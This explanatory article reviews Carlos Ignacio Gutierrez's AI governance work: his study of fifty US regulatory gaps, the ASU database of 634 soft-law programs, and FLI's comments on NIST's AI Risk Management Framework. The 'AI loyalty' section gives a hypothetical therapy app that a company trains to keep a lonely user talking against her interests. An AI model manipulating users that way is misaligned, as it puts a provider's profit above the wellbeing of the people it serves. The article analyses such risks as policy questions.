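# Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's AI governance work at Arizona State University and the Future of Life Institute

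## Regulatory gaps: the question Gutierrez began with

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez is a policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the laws, standards and voluntary rules that shape how people build and use it. According to *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, a short staff biography from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), he studies how AI affects laws that governments enforce and how to design voluntary programs credible enough to work. He catalogued fifty places where US law fits AI badly, and he and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University (ASU), built a database of 634 voluntary programs. He then moved to FLI, where he wrote to US officials about AI risk and helped to propose a definition for the European Union's AI Act.

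The catalogue matters because governments are still deciding whether AI needs new law or whether legislators and agencies can patch existing law. People on both sides tend to argue from a few striking cases. Gutierrez tried to collect and count the cases that scholars had written about, and he favored patching. At FLI he later urged the US government to prepare for systems far more general than the ones he had counted, so it matters how reliable the count is as evidence.

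### From RAND to the Future of Life Institute

Gutierrez studied finance and political science at the University of Notre Dame and development planning at University College London, according to *Dr. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, a RegHorizon biography from his time at ASU. He earned his doctorate in public policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization. The study of regulatory gaps was his dissertation, dated January 2020, and he also published it as an article in a Santa Clara University law journal.

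He then took up a fellowship in AI governance at ASU. He still held it on 7 July 2021, when the host of Carnegie Council's *Approches non contraignantes de la gouvernance de l'IA* (2021), a podcast interview in English despite its title, introduced him and Marchant as colleagues there. By 25 January 2022 he had moved to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and that day he signed its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as its AI policy researcher. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, published that November, lists his affiliation as "Independent." An undated SXSW London speaker page, *Carlos Ignacio Guiterrez* [sic], lists him as Google's policy lead for agentic AI, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and for Google Labs, the company's platform for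 early prototypes.

His two main employers are different kinds of organization. ASU's Center for Law, Science and Innovation is a research center in the university's law school, and it takes no positions on policy issues, according to a disclaimer beside its blog post *Center's AI governance research featured by premier intergovernmental organization*. But its project on voluntary AI rules, which the Charles Koch Foundation funded, did start from a point of view. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) presents such rules as an alternative to traditional regulation, on the grounds that traditional regulation can hold back innovation and quickly go out of date. FLI is an advocacy organization. One of its objectives, according to the letter Gutierrez signed, is to raise awareness of improbable but catastrophic AI risks and to press for tools and policies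 that reduce them.

Both halves of his work depend on the distinction between hard law and soft law. Hard law is legislation and regulation that a government can enforce directly. Soft law sets substantive expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. Examples include professional codes of conduct, industry standards, and companies' published principles. Governments write soft law too, for instance when they issue non-binding guidelines for developers of autonomous vehicles.

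People who favor soft law usually start from the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislation and regulation. In the Carnegie Council interview, Gutierrez explained that a new technology needs money and ideas, while a statute is bound to be slower because legislators have to agree, the executive has to sign and outside interests have to accept it. Marchant's example is nanotechnology. In discussions he joined in the mid-2000s, some people insisted that only hard law could govern it. Fifteen years later, he wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology.

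### Fifty gaps from 241 articles

A regulatory gap arises when existing law does not adequately deal with what a technology makes possible. In *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, which he wrote for the Washington think tank Brookings to summarize his study, Gutierrez gives the example of in vitro fertilization. The technology allowed a child to have one woman as its biological mother and another as its birth mother, so policymakers had to work out rights and duties that nobody had needed before.

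Gutierrez looked for the gaps that AI opens by carrying out a systematic review, a method best known from medicine, where researchers use it to pool the results of clinical trials. The reviewer writes a protocol in advance that sets where to search and what to include, then screens everything the search finds, to avoid picking only the articles that suit a conclusion. Gutierrez searched four academic databases covering the hard and social sciences and found 5,240 articles. Screening left 241 relevant ones, published between 1976 and February 2018. From these he identified fifty regulatory gaps in the United States, some that already existed and others that scholars expected. Most were in federal and state law. Applications of AI, such as self-driving cars, caused more of the gaps than its underlying methods did.

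He then sorted the fifty gaps into four types, using a scheme adapted from Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology. His conclusion relies heavily on how many gaps fall into each type.

Novelty is the type of gap that most obviously calls for new rules, because the technology makes possible some behavior that government has to address with a measure made for it. Only six of the fifty gaps (12 percent) are of this type. Gutierrez's example is an algorithm that reads X-rays and keeps learning from new patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has in the past validated high-risk medical devices through randomized controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to get the device or not and compare the two groups. Such trials only work if the device stays the same. An algorithm that updates itself daily may be a different algorithm by the time the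 trial ends, and inspecting it is a poor substitute for a trial because it is a "black box" whose reasoning people cannot readily follow. Gutierrez thought the FDA would probably have to adapt its standards.

Another 20 percent, or ten gaps, are cases of obsolescence, where a technology makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable. In 1988 California mandated a 20 percent discount on car insurance for people with safe driving records, which rewards careful driving. If autonomous cars become common, their owners could claim the discount without driving, and it would no longer encourage careful driving because insurance prices do not affect how the software drives.

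Targeting gaps occur when a rule still works but covers the wrong cases. A law may be over-inclusive, applying to a technology when this does not serve the law's purpose, or under-inclusive, leaving out a technology it ought to cover. These two types account for thirteen gaps, or 26 percent. Gutierrez's example of over-inclusion is Colorado's drunk-driving law, which appears to make no distinction between a human's decisions and those of a fully autonomous car. If such a car malfunctioned and killed a person while taking home someone who had been drinking, a court might hold the passenger responsible as an impaired driver, even though the passenger was not controlling the car.

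The last type, uncertainty, is by far the largest, with twenty-one gaps, or 42 percent. In these cases the technology is hard to classify, so it is unclear how existing rules apply to it. For example, in 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive defining autonomous weapon systems. Scholars argued that several weapons already in the American inventory met the definition, while the government officially held that no such weapons existed yet. This doubt about what counts as an autonomous weapon has hampered international efforts to control them.

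### Why he thought the old law would do

Gutierrez reasoned that only novel gaps, the smallest group, require a government to create something specifically for AI. In the other 88 percent, a rule already exists, and somebody has to retire it, change its scope or say whether it applies. He used the FDA example to argue that even novel gaps can be addressed through adaptation. He concluded that few if any of AI's challenges require an overhaul of government, and that existing US policy was "relatively well-suited" to withstand them.

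He added a caveat at the very end: future applications and methods of AI "may tell a different story."

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues against the belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking, and traces the reflex to call for new statutes and agencies from the printing press to generative AI. Gutierrez's argument has the advantage of being based on a list, so readers can check how far the list supports his conclusion.

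One problem is that the conclusion rules out little. An overhaul of government is an extreme remedy, and a new statute on medical algorithms would fall well short of it. So, arguably, would a licensing scheme for AI developers or a new federal agency. A reader could accept all fifty of his classifications and still want much more hard law. "Adaptation" is also a broad term. Asking the FDA to replace the randomized trial with another safety test for devices that change every day would be a major change, even if the agency and its legal powers stayed the same.

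The boundaries between the types are also unclear. Gutierrez classifies the self-updating algorithm as novelty, but the FDA already had a standard for such devices and the technology made it unworkable, which sounds a lot like obsolescence. The safe-driver discount could be classed as over-inclusion, since it would reward owners it was never meant to reward. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) classifies the problems differently. It treats uncertainty about how law applies as the broad category and divides it into gaps, where no rule clearly covers the case, and overlaps, where more than one does. The exact percentages therefore depend on the scheme and on who applies it. Gutierrez prescribes adaptation for all four types, however, so reclassifying a case does not change the prescription.

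A more serious problem is that he counted gaps without weighing them. California's insurance discount and the legal status of autonomous weapons each count as one of the fifty gaps, or 2 percent of the total. If the discount fails, some car owners pay less than they should. If governments cannot agree on which weapons are autonomous, they cannot agree on limits for them either. A single gap like the second could matter more than the other forty-nine combined. The 12 percent figure therefore measures how often scholars identified a novel problem, but not how much of the potential harm from AI comes from novel problems.

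Gutierrez also could not count gaps that nobody had written about. His review found gaps that academics had noticed, and legal academics are likely to notice where a technology causes problems for a rule they already know. Two of his four published examples concern how traffic or insurance law applies to self-driving cars. A problem that involves no existing rule is easier to miss. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019), published a year before Gutierrez finished his dissertation, says that many of AI's risks lie outside the jurisdiction of any existing agency, and lists unemployment caused by technology, relationships between people and machines, biased algorithms and existential risk from future superintelligence. If Marchant was right, there may be no agency whose rules could be patched to address those risks. Like Gutierrez, Marchant did not want a comprehensive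 AI statute, because he thought the technology too varied and fast-moving for one. But Marchant doubted that hard law could cope with AI, whereas Gutierrez had found that it mostly could.

The newest article in the sample is from February 2018, before the large language models that now power chatbots. All four of his examples concern a product with a settled use, and somebody was already responsible for regulating that use: the FDA for diagnosis, the states for cars and insurance, and the Department of Defense for weapons. A language model, which learns from huge quantities of text, has no settled use. It can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so it is much less clear whose rules should change. His scheme works better for particular harms these models cause than for deciding how to regulate the models themselves. For example, when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes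 it to a real person, whether anyone has committed defamation looks like an ordinary uncertainty gap, which courts can work on with existing law.

Gutierrez later used the same basic method with Uuk and other colleagues for a 2024 taxonomy of the society-wide AI risks that scholars describe, choosing 86 papers from an initial 1,781 documents. One of its thirteen categories is governance, the risk that AI is so complex, and changes so fast, that regulation and oversight fail systemically. The researchers recorded such claims without judging whether they were plausible, so the category is not evidence that US law has failed. It does suggest that a search for regulatory gaps would now find concerns that fixing a discount or a definition would not resolve.

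Even where patching an existing law is the right remedy, it can require legislation, as changing Colorado's definition of a driver does. Amending an old rule takes much the same agreement among legislators, the executive and interested parties as creating a new one, so the pacing problem applies to both. The study showed at most that the law of the time could be adapted, and left open whether anyone would adapt it soon enough. By July 2021 Gutierrez was emphasizing this difficulty himself. He told his Carnegie Council interviewer that hard law for AI was missing because it is very difficult to create, not because people did not want it, and that soft law could substitute for it or complement it.

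## Soft law: the ASU database and what makes voluntary rules work

Soft law can stand in for missing legislation only if organizations follow it, and the ASU project aimed to explain why they sometimes do. Gutierrez described its three parts as past, present and future: a history of soft law in older technologies, a database of existing soft law programs for AI, and proposals for making such programs work better.

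For the history, the team invited four scholars to write case studies of nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communication technologies. ASU News reported that the case studies appeared in a special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*. Adam Thierer, who wrote about communications, describes dozens of interviews and extensive historical research in Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021). In the July 2021 podcast interview, also available as Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Marchant said that overall, some programs had succeeded and many had failed. The special issue closed with *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* by Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020), which examines what had led organizations to put soft law into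 practice.

The proposals came from two workshops in 2020 and appeared in December 2021 as a double special issue with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also writes technical standards. In their introduction, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) describe articles on how insurers, review boards and the American Bar Association could push companies toward better AI.

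The Charles Koch Foundation gave the project $460,000 for September 2019 to June 2022, according to Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, and another $430,000 for January 2023 to August 2024, according to Arizona State University's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*. Charles Koch has long funded groups that oppose regulation, so readers may reasonably be wary of research his foundation funded that presents an alternative to regulation. Two of the IEEE authors also worked at the Charles Koch Institute. They recommended hard law for the government's own use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial uses. At least one of the project's articles states that the funder had no role in study design or analysis, and the project's best-known finding is unflattering to soft law. The money is more likely to have influenced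 the choice of question than the findings. The workshops focused on how to make soft law more trustworthy and effective, not on whether a statute would do better.

### The 634 programs

The database came from a scoping review, which maps what exists on a subject. To be included, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, address the governance or management of an AI method or application, and have been published by 31 December 2019. The team recorded 14 variables for each program and labeled its text using a set of 93 themes and sub-themes, as Marchant and Gutierrez explained in *Soft law 2.0*, a post for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Someone drafting a policy on autonomous weapons, for example, could use the labels to find every passage on the subject.

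| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary program | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 1.9% |

About 90 percent of these programs dated from 2017 to 2019, according to *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the authors' own summary for Brookings. Only 20 dated from before 2015.

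Governments made soft law more often than any other group, which surprised both researchers. Their share was 36 percent, according to the Brookings summary, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits made another 21 percent. In the interview, Gutierrez put the government share at "40-something percent" and said the boom began in 2016, but he was speaking spontaneously, so the written figures are more reliable.

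In the United States, governments acting alone produced 24 percent of programs and companies acting alone produced 23 percent. In Europe, the figures were 51 percent and 1.4 percent. Gutierrez attributed the difference to political philosophy, with Europe more precautionary and the United States more hands-off.

That explanation may account for less of the low corporate share than it seems to. The European percentages imply only about 70 programs, only one of them from a company acting alone, yet the OECD post mentions AI guidelines from Deutsche Telekom, and other large European companies had published principles by 2019. The Brookings summary also lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe. "Europe" in this comparison therefore probably means mostly continent-wide bodies such as the EU institutions, with national programs listed under their own countries, which would make a low corporate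 share unsurprising.

The search was also mainly in English. Gutierrez acknowledged this in the interview and said the team used Google Translate for programs it found in other languages. Kenya and Mauritius are the only sub-Saharan African countries in the database, and India is the only South Asian one. Rich countries may write more soft law, but a search mainly in English would exaggerate the difference.

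### Most programs publish no means of carrying them out

The project's central finding is that only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mention any implementation mechanism, meaning a way to carry out the program or check on it.

In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) examined the mechanisms that did turn up. The team sorted them on a grid by whether they draw on an organization's own resources or those of independent third parties, and by whether they are levers (actions an organization can take) or roles (the people who take them).

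| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Third-party verification, leverage over others |
| Roles | Champions, units, committees, commitment from top executives | Committees |

Suppose a company that sells hiring software adopts a principle of fairness. Training its engineers to test for bias would be an internal lever. Appointing an employee to champion the principle, with the authority to delay a release, would be an internal role. For an external lever, the company could pay an auditor to verify its test results, or a large customer could refuse to buy untested software. As a regulatory lawyer, Marchant had seen companies that were worried about misuse of their products enforce soft law through their supply chains. An outside committee that reviewed the software would be an external role.

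The boundaries between these categories are loose. The Brookings summary counts committees as levers, while the OECD post counts them as roles. A mechanism can also exist formally but have no power. In her article on review boards for the IEEE issue, Sara Jordan argued that an AI review board first needs the authority to compel action. Marchant similarly said that programs without the support of chief executives had been much less effective.

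The 30 percent figure could mislead in either direction. Gutierrez noted that some programs may have unpublished mechanisms. Over half of the database consists of recommendations and strategies, and 82 percent of all programs aim to influence outsiders. A think tank that recommends something to governments has no staff to train in carrying it out, so a missing mechanism is less damning there than in a company's own code of conduct. On the other hand, a program counted toward the 30 percent if it mentioned training even once. The figure would be more informative if it covered only programs whose makers had promised to act themselves.

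### Three reasons to comply

A mechanism helps only if an organization wants to use it. In the case studies, Gutierrez identified three incentives that had made soft law work.

One reason companies comply with voluntary government guidelines is that they expect binding rules (hard law) if they don't. Gutierrez's example was self-driving cars, for which about 14 or 15 countries had issued guidelines on development and testing without specific national regulation.

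Companies may also write the rules themselves to avoid hard law. After US senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993, the industry worried that Congress might mandate a labeling system, so it created the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns each game an age rating. Console makers and large retailers generally refuse unrated games, which helps keep the system going because a publisher that opts out loses most of its market.

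Few AI risks are as well suited to voluntary rules. A rating costs a publisher little, and shoppers can see whether a box has one, whereas nobody can tell from a chatbot's website whether its developer tested it properly.

The remaining incentive is self-interest, which covers anything else an organization gains by complying. Marchant's best example, in his Carnegie Council essay of September 2021, was stem-cell research, where scientists who want to publish in the top journals must show that they follow agreed standards. Insurers had a similar effect on nanotechnology by setting conditions for coverage while regulators were still working out definitions and test methods. The law can also encourage compliance indirectly. In the United States, a court may treat an accepted standard as the level of care it expects of a company, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that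 breaks its public promises, because that is a deceptive business practice.

Critics see the avoidance of hard law as a problem. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who joined the interview, asked whether companies might use the illusion of soft law to thwart effective regulation. The 2021 primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* observes that organizations had in many cases used their internal guidance to argue against hard law. Angela Daly, a law and technology scholar, told Tech Monitor that industry sometimes uses ethics to look busy and fend off regulation.

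Marchant conceded that companies can "absolutely" misuse soft law and that some do. But the problem isn't limited to those companies, because the rating board, his and Gutierrez's model of success, was itself an effort to keep Congress from legislating. Whether it was a good outcome depends on how the ratings compare with the labels Congress would have required, which can't be determined from a theory of why companies comply.

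The three incentives also explain past cases more easily than they predict new ones. If a program worked, someone must have had a reason to follow it, and self-interest is broad enough to cover almost any reason. To test the theory, a researcher would have to identify the incentives before knowing whether the program succeeded.

### The argument for Soft Law 2.0

Marchant and Gutierrez called their remedy Soft Law 2.0, a name they used for both the OECD post and a law-review article, *Soft Law 2.0* (Marchant and Gutierrez, 2023). They argue that hard law on AI will come slowly, so AI governance will have to rely heavily on soft law in the meantime. Organizations carry out a voluntary program only if they have an incentive to, and even a willing organization needs a mechanism to turn the program's words into things its staff do. Most AI programs publish no such mechanism. Marchant and Gutierrez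 conclude that whoever writes a program should build both incentives and mechanisms into it from the start.

The premise about hard law has held up fairly well. In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Marchant (2023) gave an example that also bears on Gutierrez's earlier optimism about updating old rules. The FDA had explored certifying complex medical software in advance as a more flexible way to approve it, but dropped the idea in 2022 after deciding that it did not fit the agency's existing statutory powers. Europe passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024, but soft law remains important elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 101 instruments and describes soft law as "the hardest working tier." Only 32 of the recommendations in those instruments came from a body that could enforce them.

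The conclusion is weak because whoever writes a program can include training or an audit, but usually not an incentive. Legislators control the threat of legislation, and insurers decide what they will cover. The advice therefore suits organizations, such as journals, funders and government buyers, that already control something companies want. It is much less useful to a professional society whose members can ignore its rules. The OECD post also acknowledges that more experimentation and research are needed to learn which combination of incentives and mechanisms works best.

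Soft Law 2.0 is mainly a reply to the charge of ethics-washing, the practice of publishing principles instead of changing anything. Marchant said companies had earned the public's distrust, citing Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal and Google's firing of some of its ethicists. He said they could no longer expect a list of principles to satisfy anyone. He proposed adding consequences and bringing in independent outsiders.

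Democratic legitimacy is a harder problem, because a program could be well enforced and still lack it. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that democratically accountable bodies should make the value choices involved in governing AI, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for innovation. Clark works at the AI company Anthropic, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators, whose services companies would have to buy.

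Marchant replied that people wrongly equate soft law with industry self-regulation, when governments make it most often and Europe, where the objection is strongest, uses a great deal of it. He added that an IEEE working group on AI governance had opened its meetings to non-members and moved them online, so that philosophy students could argue with experts from large companies. Wider participation helps, but the people who attend such meetings don't represent the electorate, and a government agency's guideline may not have gone through a legislature.

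There are also too many programs. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards and describes soft-law efforts as overlapping, fragmented and competing. Marchant had anticipated this problem. He said that a nanotechnology company might face about eight different standards for risk management, but that no company could follow 600 AI programs. He hoped that standards bodies would coordinate. Soft Law 2.0 does little about the problem, and with hundreds of programs available, a company can choose an undemanding one.

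### Whether companies keep their promises

The database did not measure compliance, and a published mechanism is not evidence of it, but later research has tried to measure it. In 2023 the White House began obtaining voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

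These scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights and had good reasons not to publish the details. The result still fits Gutierrez's diagnosis, since the companies had made promises without an independent body to check them. But a theory that concentrates on how programs are designed does not easily explain the gap between OpenAI and the average. The companies had made much the same promises, so something about the companies themselves must also have mattered.

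Anthropic's promise to pause is a more direct test. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The policy later added an officer to oversee it, which counts as an internal role in the ASU grid. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a statement calling the company unsafe cited that decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

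Gutierrez had told Tech Monitor years earlier that if organizations did not see enforcing a program as in their interest, "it will certainly be abandoned." Marchant had warned in his Carnegie Council essay that AI companies would be especially hard to hold to guidelines that hurt their profits. A company that pauses alone falls behind rivals that keep training. The episode supports both men's points about incentives and suggests that mechanisms have little effect once the incentive is gone.

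In the United States, the threat of hard law, on which two of the three incentives depend, may have weakened. Marchant begins the abstract for a later article, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, by noting that the federal government is not regulating AI and is threatening states that do. The abstract is included in Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology's *Gary E. Marchant — Articles*. The article's title refers to a different incentive, protection from lawsuits. A state would have to write that protection into hard law, because a private standards body cannot grant it on its own.

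## From soft law to AI safety advocacy: FLI and the US risk framework

Gutierrez's research on incentives reached the US government through FLI. On 29 July 2021 NIST asked the public for advice on a planned guide to managing AI risks, and Jared Brown (2021), FLI's senior advisor for government affairs, submitted the institute's comments. He recommended that NIST study the ASU database and cited a paper by Gutierrez on the three incentives that lead organizations to follow soft law. Gutierrez moved to FLI around that time, so he may have helped write the comments, or FLI may just have read his work.

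The guide became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which a 2020 act of Congress had directed NIST to write. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions: map, measure, manage and govern. A company that sells hiring software would map its risks by working out who uses the software and whom it could harm. It might measure them by testing whether the software rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Managing them means deciding whether to release the software, fixing the problems the tests found and being able to switch it off. Governing covers how the company organizes this work, such as who is responsible for it and how it trains staff.

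The AI RMF is soft law because no company has to use it, and NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. In its comments on the first draft, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used Gutierrez's vocabulary, writing that the government needed to offer developers "a soft law alternative" for assessing AI's effects. The AI RMF is better equipped with implementation mechanisms than most programs in the ASU database, including staff training, responsibility for top executives and a role for independent assessors. But it lacks an incentive, and NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself provide one.

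### What FLI asked for

FLI commented on the framework twice in 2022. In January, Gutierrez and three colleagues, including Brown, signed a letter about NIST's concept paper, a short outline of the planned framework. FLI signed its later comments on the first draft only as an organization and named Gutierrez as its contact. The letter Gutierrez signed in January already contained every major request in those comments except a list of six kinds of risk.

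FLI's first priority was for NIST to emphasize catastrophic risks, meaning events that are unlikely but would be disastrous. A company has little reason to spend money on preventing a disaster that will probably never happen, especially if other people would suffer most of the harm. This priority predates Gutierrez's signed work for FLI. Brown opened the 2021 comments with it and also asked NIST to cover existential risks.

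FLI also asked NIST to describe a class of unacceptable risks, meaning those that no precaution by the developer would make acceptable. It cited a German government commission that had considered a full or partial ban on the most dangerous algorithmic systems. In its January letter, FLI said it was worried about technologies including weapons, AI-powered viruses and hacking tools, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. It acknowledged that NIST is not a regulator and cannot ban anything, but hoped that an official label would stigmatize such systems.

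FLI also wanted clear guidance on when companies should stop developing a system or refrain from deploying it, and it wanted companies to write down how they weighed a system's benefits against its risks. NIST had defined "risk" to include good outcomes as well as bad ones, and FLI feared that commercial pressure would lead companies to focus on the good ones. In its comments on the first draft, it added that companies should not combine the two into a net score. Suppose a company expects a medical chatbot to help a million patients and seriously mislead a thousand. A net score would show only a large benefit, while a written account would show that someone had accepted a thousand dangerous answers, and why.

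Finally, FLI wanted the framework to cover general-purpose systems, including "foundation models," large models that developers adapt to many uses. As Brown had explained in 2021, risk assessment usually starts from what a system is for, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose system, so the assessment must not depend on knowing them. A partial remedy is what NIST calls knowledge limits, where a system detects cases it was not designed for or cannot answer reliably. FLI noted that these limits may be substantively different for a general-purpose system, which has to account for far more situations.

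### Six kinds of aggregate risk

In its comments on the first draft, FLI listed six ways in which harm can escape an ordinary assessment, often because small or unlikely harms add up. It suggested that red teams, groups that try to make a system fail, look for each of them:

- **Accumulated risk:** small harms build up over time into a major one.
- **Accrued risk:** a disaster that is unlikely in the short term becomes significantly likely over a longer period.
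- **Correlation risk:** many users or copies of a system make related decisions, causing harm that tests of a single copy would miss.
- **Latent risk:** harm appears only after release, when the system's surroundings, uses or abilities change.
- **Compounding risk:** harm occurs only in combination with another problem or an unexpected condition.
- **Adversarial risk:** someone searches for inputs that make the system cause harm.

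If a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and the years are independent, its chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. The accrued risk over the decade is therefore almost 10 percent, but a company that reviewed its risks one year at a time would estimate only 1 percent in each review.

As an example of correlation risk, suppose hundreds of employers buy the same hiring software, which wrongly marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. Each employer's accuracy test might look acceptable, because the software is right about most applicants. But all the employers would reject the same people, some of whom might find no work in their occupation.

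The list works better as a set of prompts than as a classification. Latent and compounding risks overlap, since both can depend on a change in conditions. Adversarial risk need not accumulate, because one attacker can do serious damage with one input. FLI also asked red teams to consider the risks together but did not explain how to measure or combine them.

### AI loyalty

FLI's other unusual proposal was AI loyalty. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI vice president who signed the January letter, had developed the concept with academic colleagues. A loyal system puts its user's interests first, as a doctor or lawyer must, and discloses any conflict of interest that its provider cannot avoid. A system is disloyal if it is less loyal than its user has been led to expect.

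AI therapy was one of FLI's examples. A lonely woman might use a therapy app, assuming it is designed to help her. If the company earns more the longer she uses it, it might train the app to keep her talking, even when she would be better off seeing friends. A human therapist who did this would breach a professional duty, but FLI argued that nothing stopped an AI system from doing it. An accuracy test would not detect the problem, because everything the app tells her could be true.

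If the company told her how it made money, her expectations might become more accurate, but the app could still manipulate her. FLI therefore thought transparency, the nearest quality on NIST's list, was not enough. Loyalty to the user can also harm other people, for example when the user wants help with a fraud. Brown had allowed for this by suggesting that a system could be loyal to several parties or follow social rules such as human rights law. Someone would still have to decide whose interests prevail when they conflict.

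### What appeared in the final framework

NIST published the final text in January 2023. It met some of FLI's requests in part and left out the most distinctive ones.

| FLI's request | NIST's final text |
|---|---|
| Emphasis on unlikely catastrophes | Gives catastrophic risk as a reason to stop, but has no passage devoted to it |
| A class of unacceptable risks | Refers to unacceptable levels of risk, but lists no unacceptable uses |
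| Guidance on when to stop | Says that development and deployment "should cease" when risks are unacceptable |
| A written record of how companies weigh risks and benefits | Calls for records of benefits, costs and remaining risks, but not explicitly of how companies balance them |
| Coverage of general-purpose systems | Covers pre-trained models and knowledge limits, but has no section on general-purpose systems |
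| Six kinds of aggregate risk | Mentions latent risks and adversarial attacks, but does not include the list |
| AI loyalty | Absent |

The closest match is NIST's statement that, if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease safely until the risks "can be sufficiently managed." But the developer decides whether such risks are present, so a company doesn't have to stop if it finds none.

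FLI may not deserve credit for that sentence. Before the January letter asked for guidance on decisions to stop development, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) had already mentioned them. NIST wrote in the first draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), that some risks raise the question of whether anyone should build a system at all. The "should cease" wording was in the second draft, and UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep it.

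FLI's clearest influence came earlier, in NIST's concept paper, and did not last. The paper described AI effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact," and stressed aggregate risks and the alignment of advanced AI, which means ensuring that a system pursues the goals people intend. Brown's 2021 comments contain almost the same passage. NIST replaced his "catastrophic or even existential risks" with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks" and otherwise changed little. In its January letter, FLI thanked NIST for emphasizing these ideas and quoted language very close to FLI's own.

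NIST then dropped the passage from the first draft. FLI and others asked it to bring back the idea of catastrophic risk. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) made the request for the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford nonprofit, in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), writing from Berkeley, made the same request in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* and also raised the dangers of general-purpose AI. NIST never restored the passage, although the final text does mention catastrophic risk.

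Because several groups wanted the same things, a match between FLI's comments and the final text cannot show whose request NIST was answering. Adoption of a request that only FLI made would be better evidence of its influence. Loyalty and the list of six risks come closest to being such requests, and NIST adopted neither. It also left out a small edit saying that companies should be able to switch systems off "temporarily or permanently." NIST did tell organizations to decide how often to review their risks, as FLI had suggested in January 2022, but the advice is so ordinary that it could have come from anyone.

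### Giving companies a reason to use it

FLI welcomed the finished framework as a "global public good," but did not expect companies to follow it without encouragement. FLI's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023), which gives Gutierrez's address as the contact, proposed four incentives. All resemble ones he and Marchant had studied at ASU.

FLI suggested that prestigious AI conferences require compliance from people who submit papers, much as journals do in stem-cell research. Insurers, who had already influenced nanotechnology companies, could offer better coverage to organizations that use the AI RMF or something similar. Governments could favor compliant suppliers, much as companies do in their supply chains. FLI also wanted to encourage consumers to think well of organizations that publicly commit resources to the framework.

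The ASU scheme classes all four incentives as self-interest. FLI's statement left out the two incentives that depend on the prospect of hard law, although Brown had listed both in 2021. Some of the four are also weak. A conference rule would not affect a company that keeps its most important work secret. Insurers rely on records of past losses, which hardly exist for the catastrophes that most worried FLI. Consumers cannot easily tell whether a public commitment has changed anything inside a company. Government purchasing looks the most promising, because an agency can write its conditions into a contract.

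While at FLI in 2022, Gutierrez had used the ASU database to examine purchasing in an article for The Regulatory Review, *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*. He found the word "procurement" in 44 of the database's 634 programs and compiled 86 relevant statements. Governments had made 88 percent of these, alone or with other organizations. In 72 percent of the statements, the organization addressed people within its own sphere of influence, whereas most programs in the full database aimed to influence outsiders.

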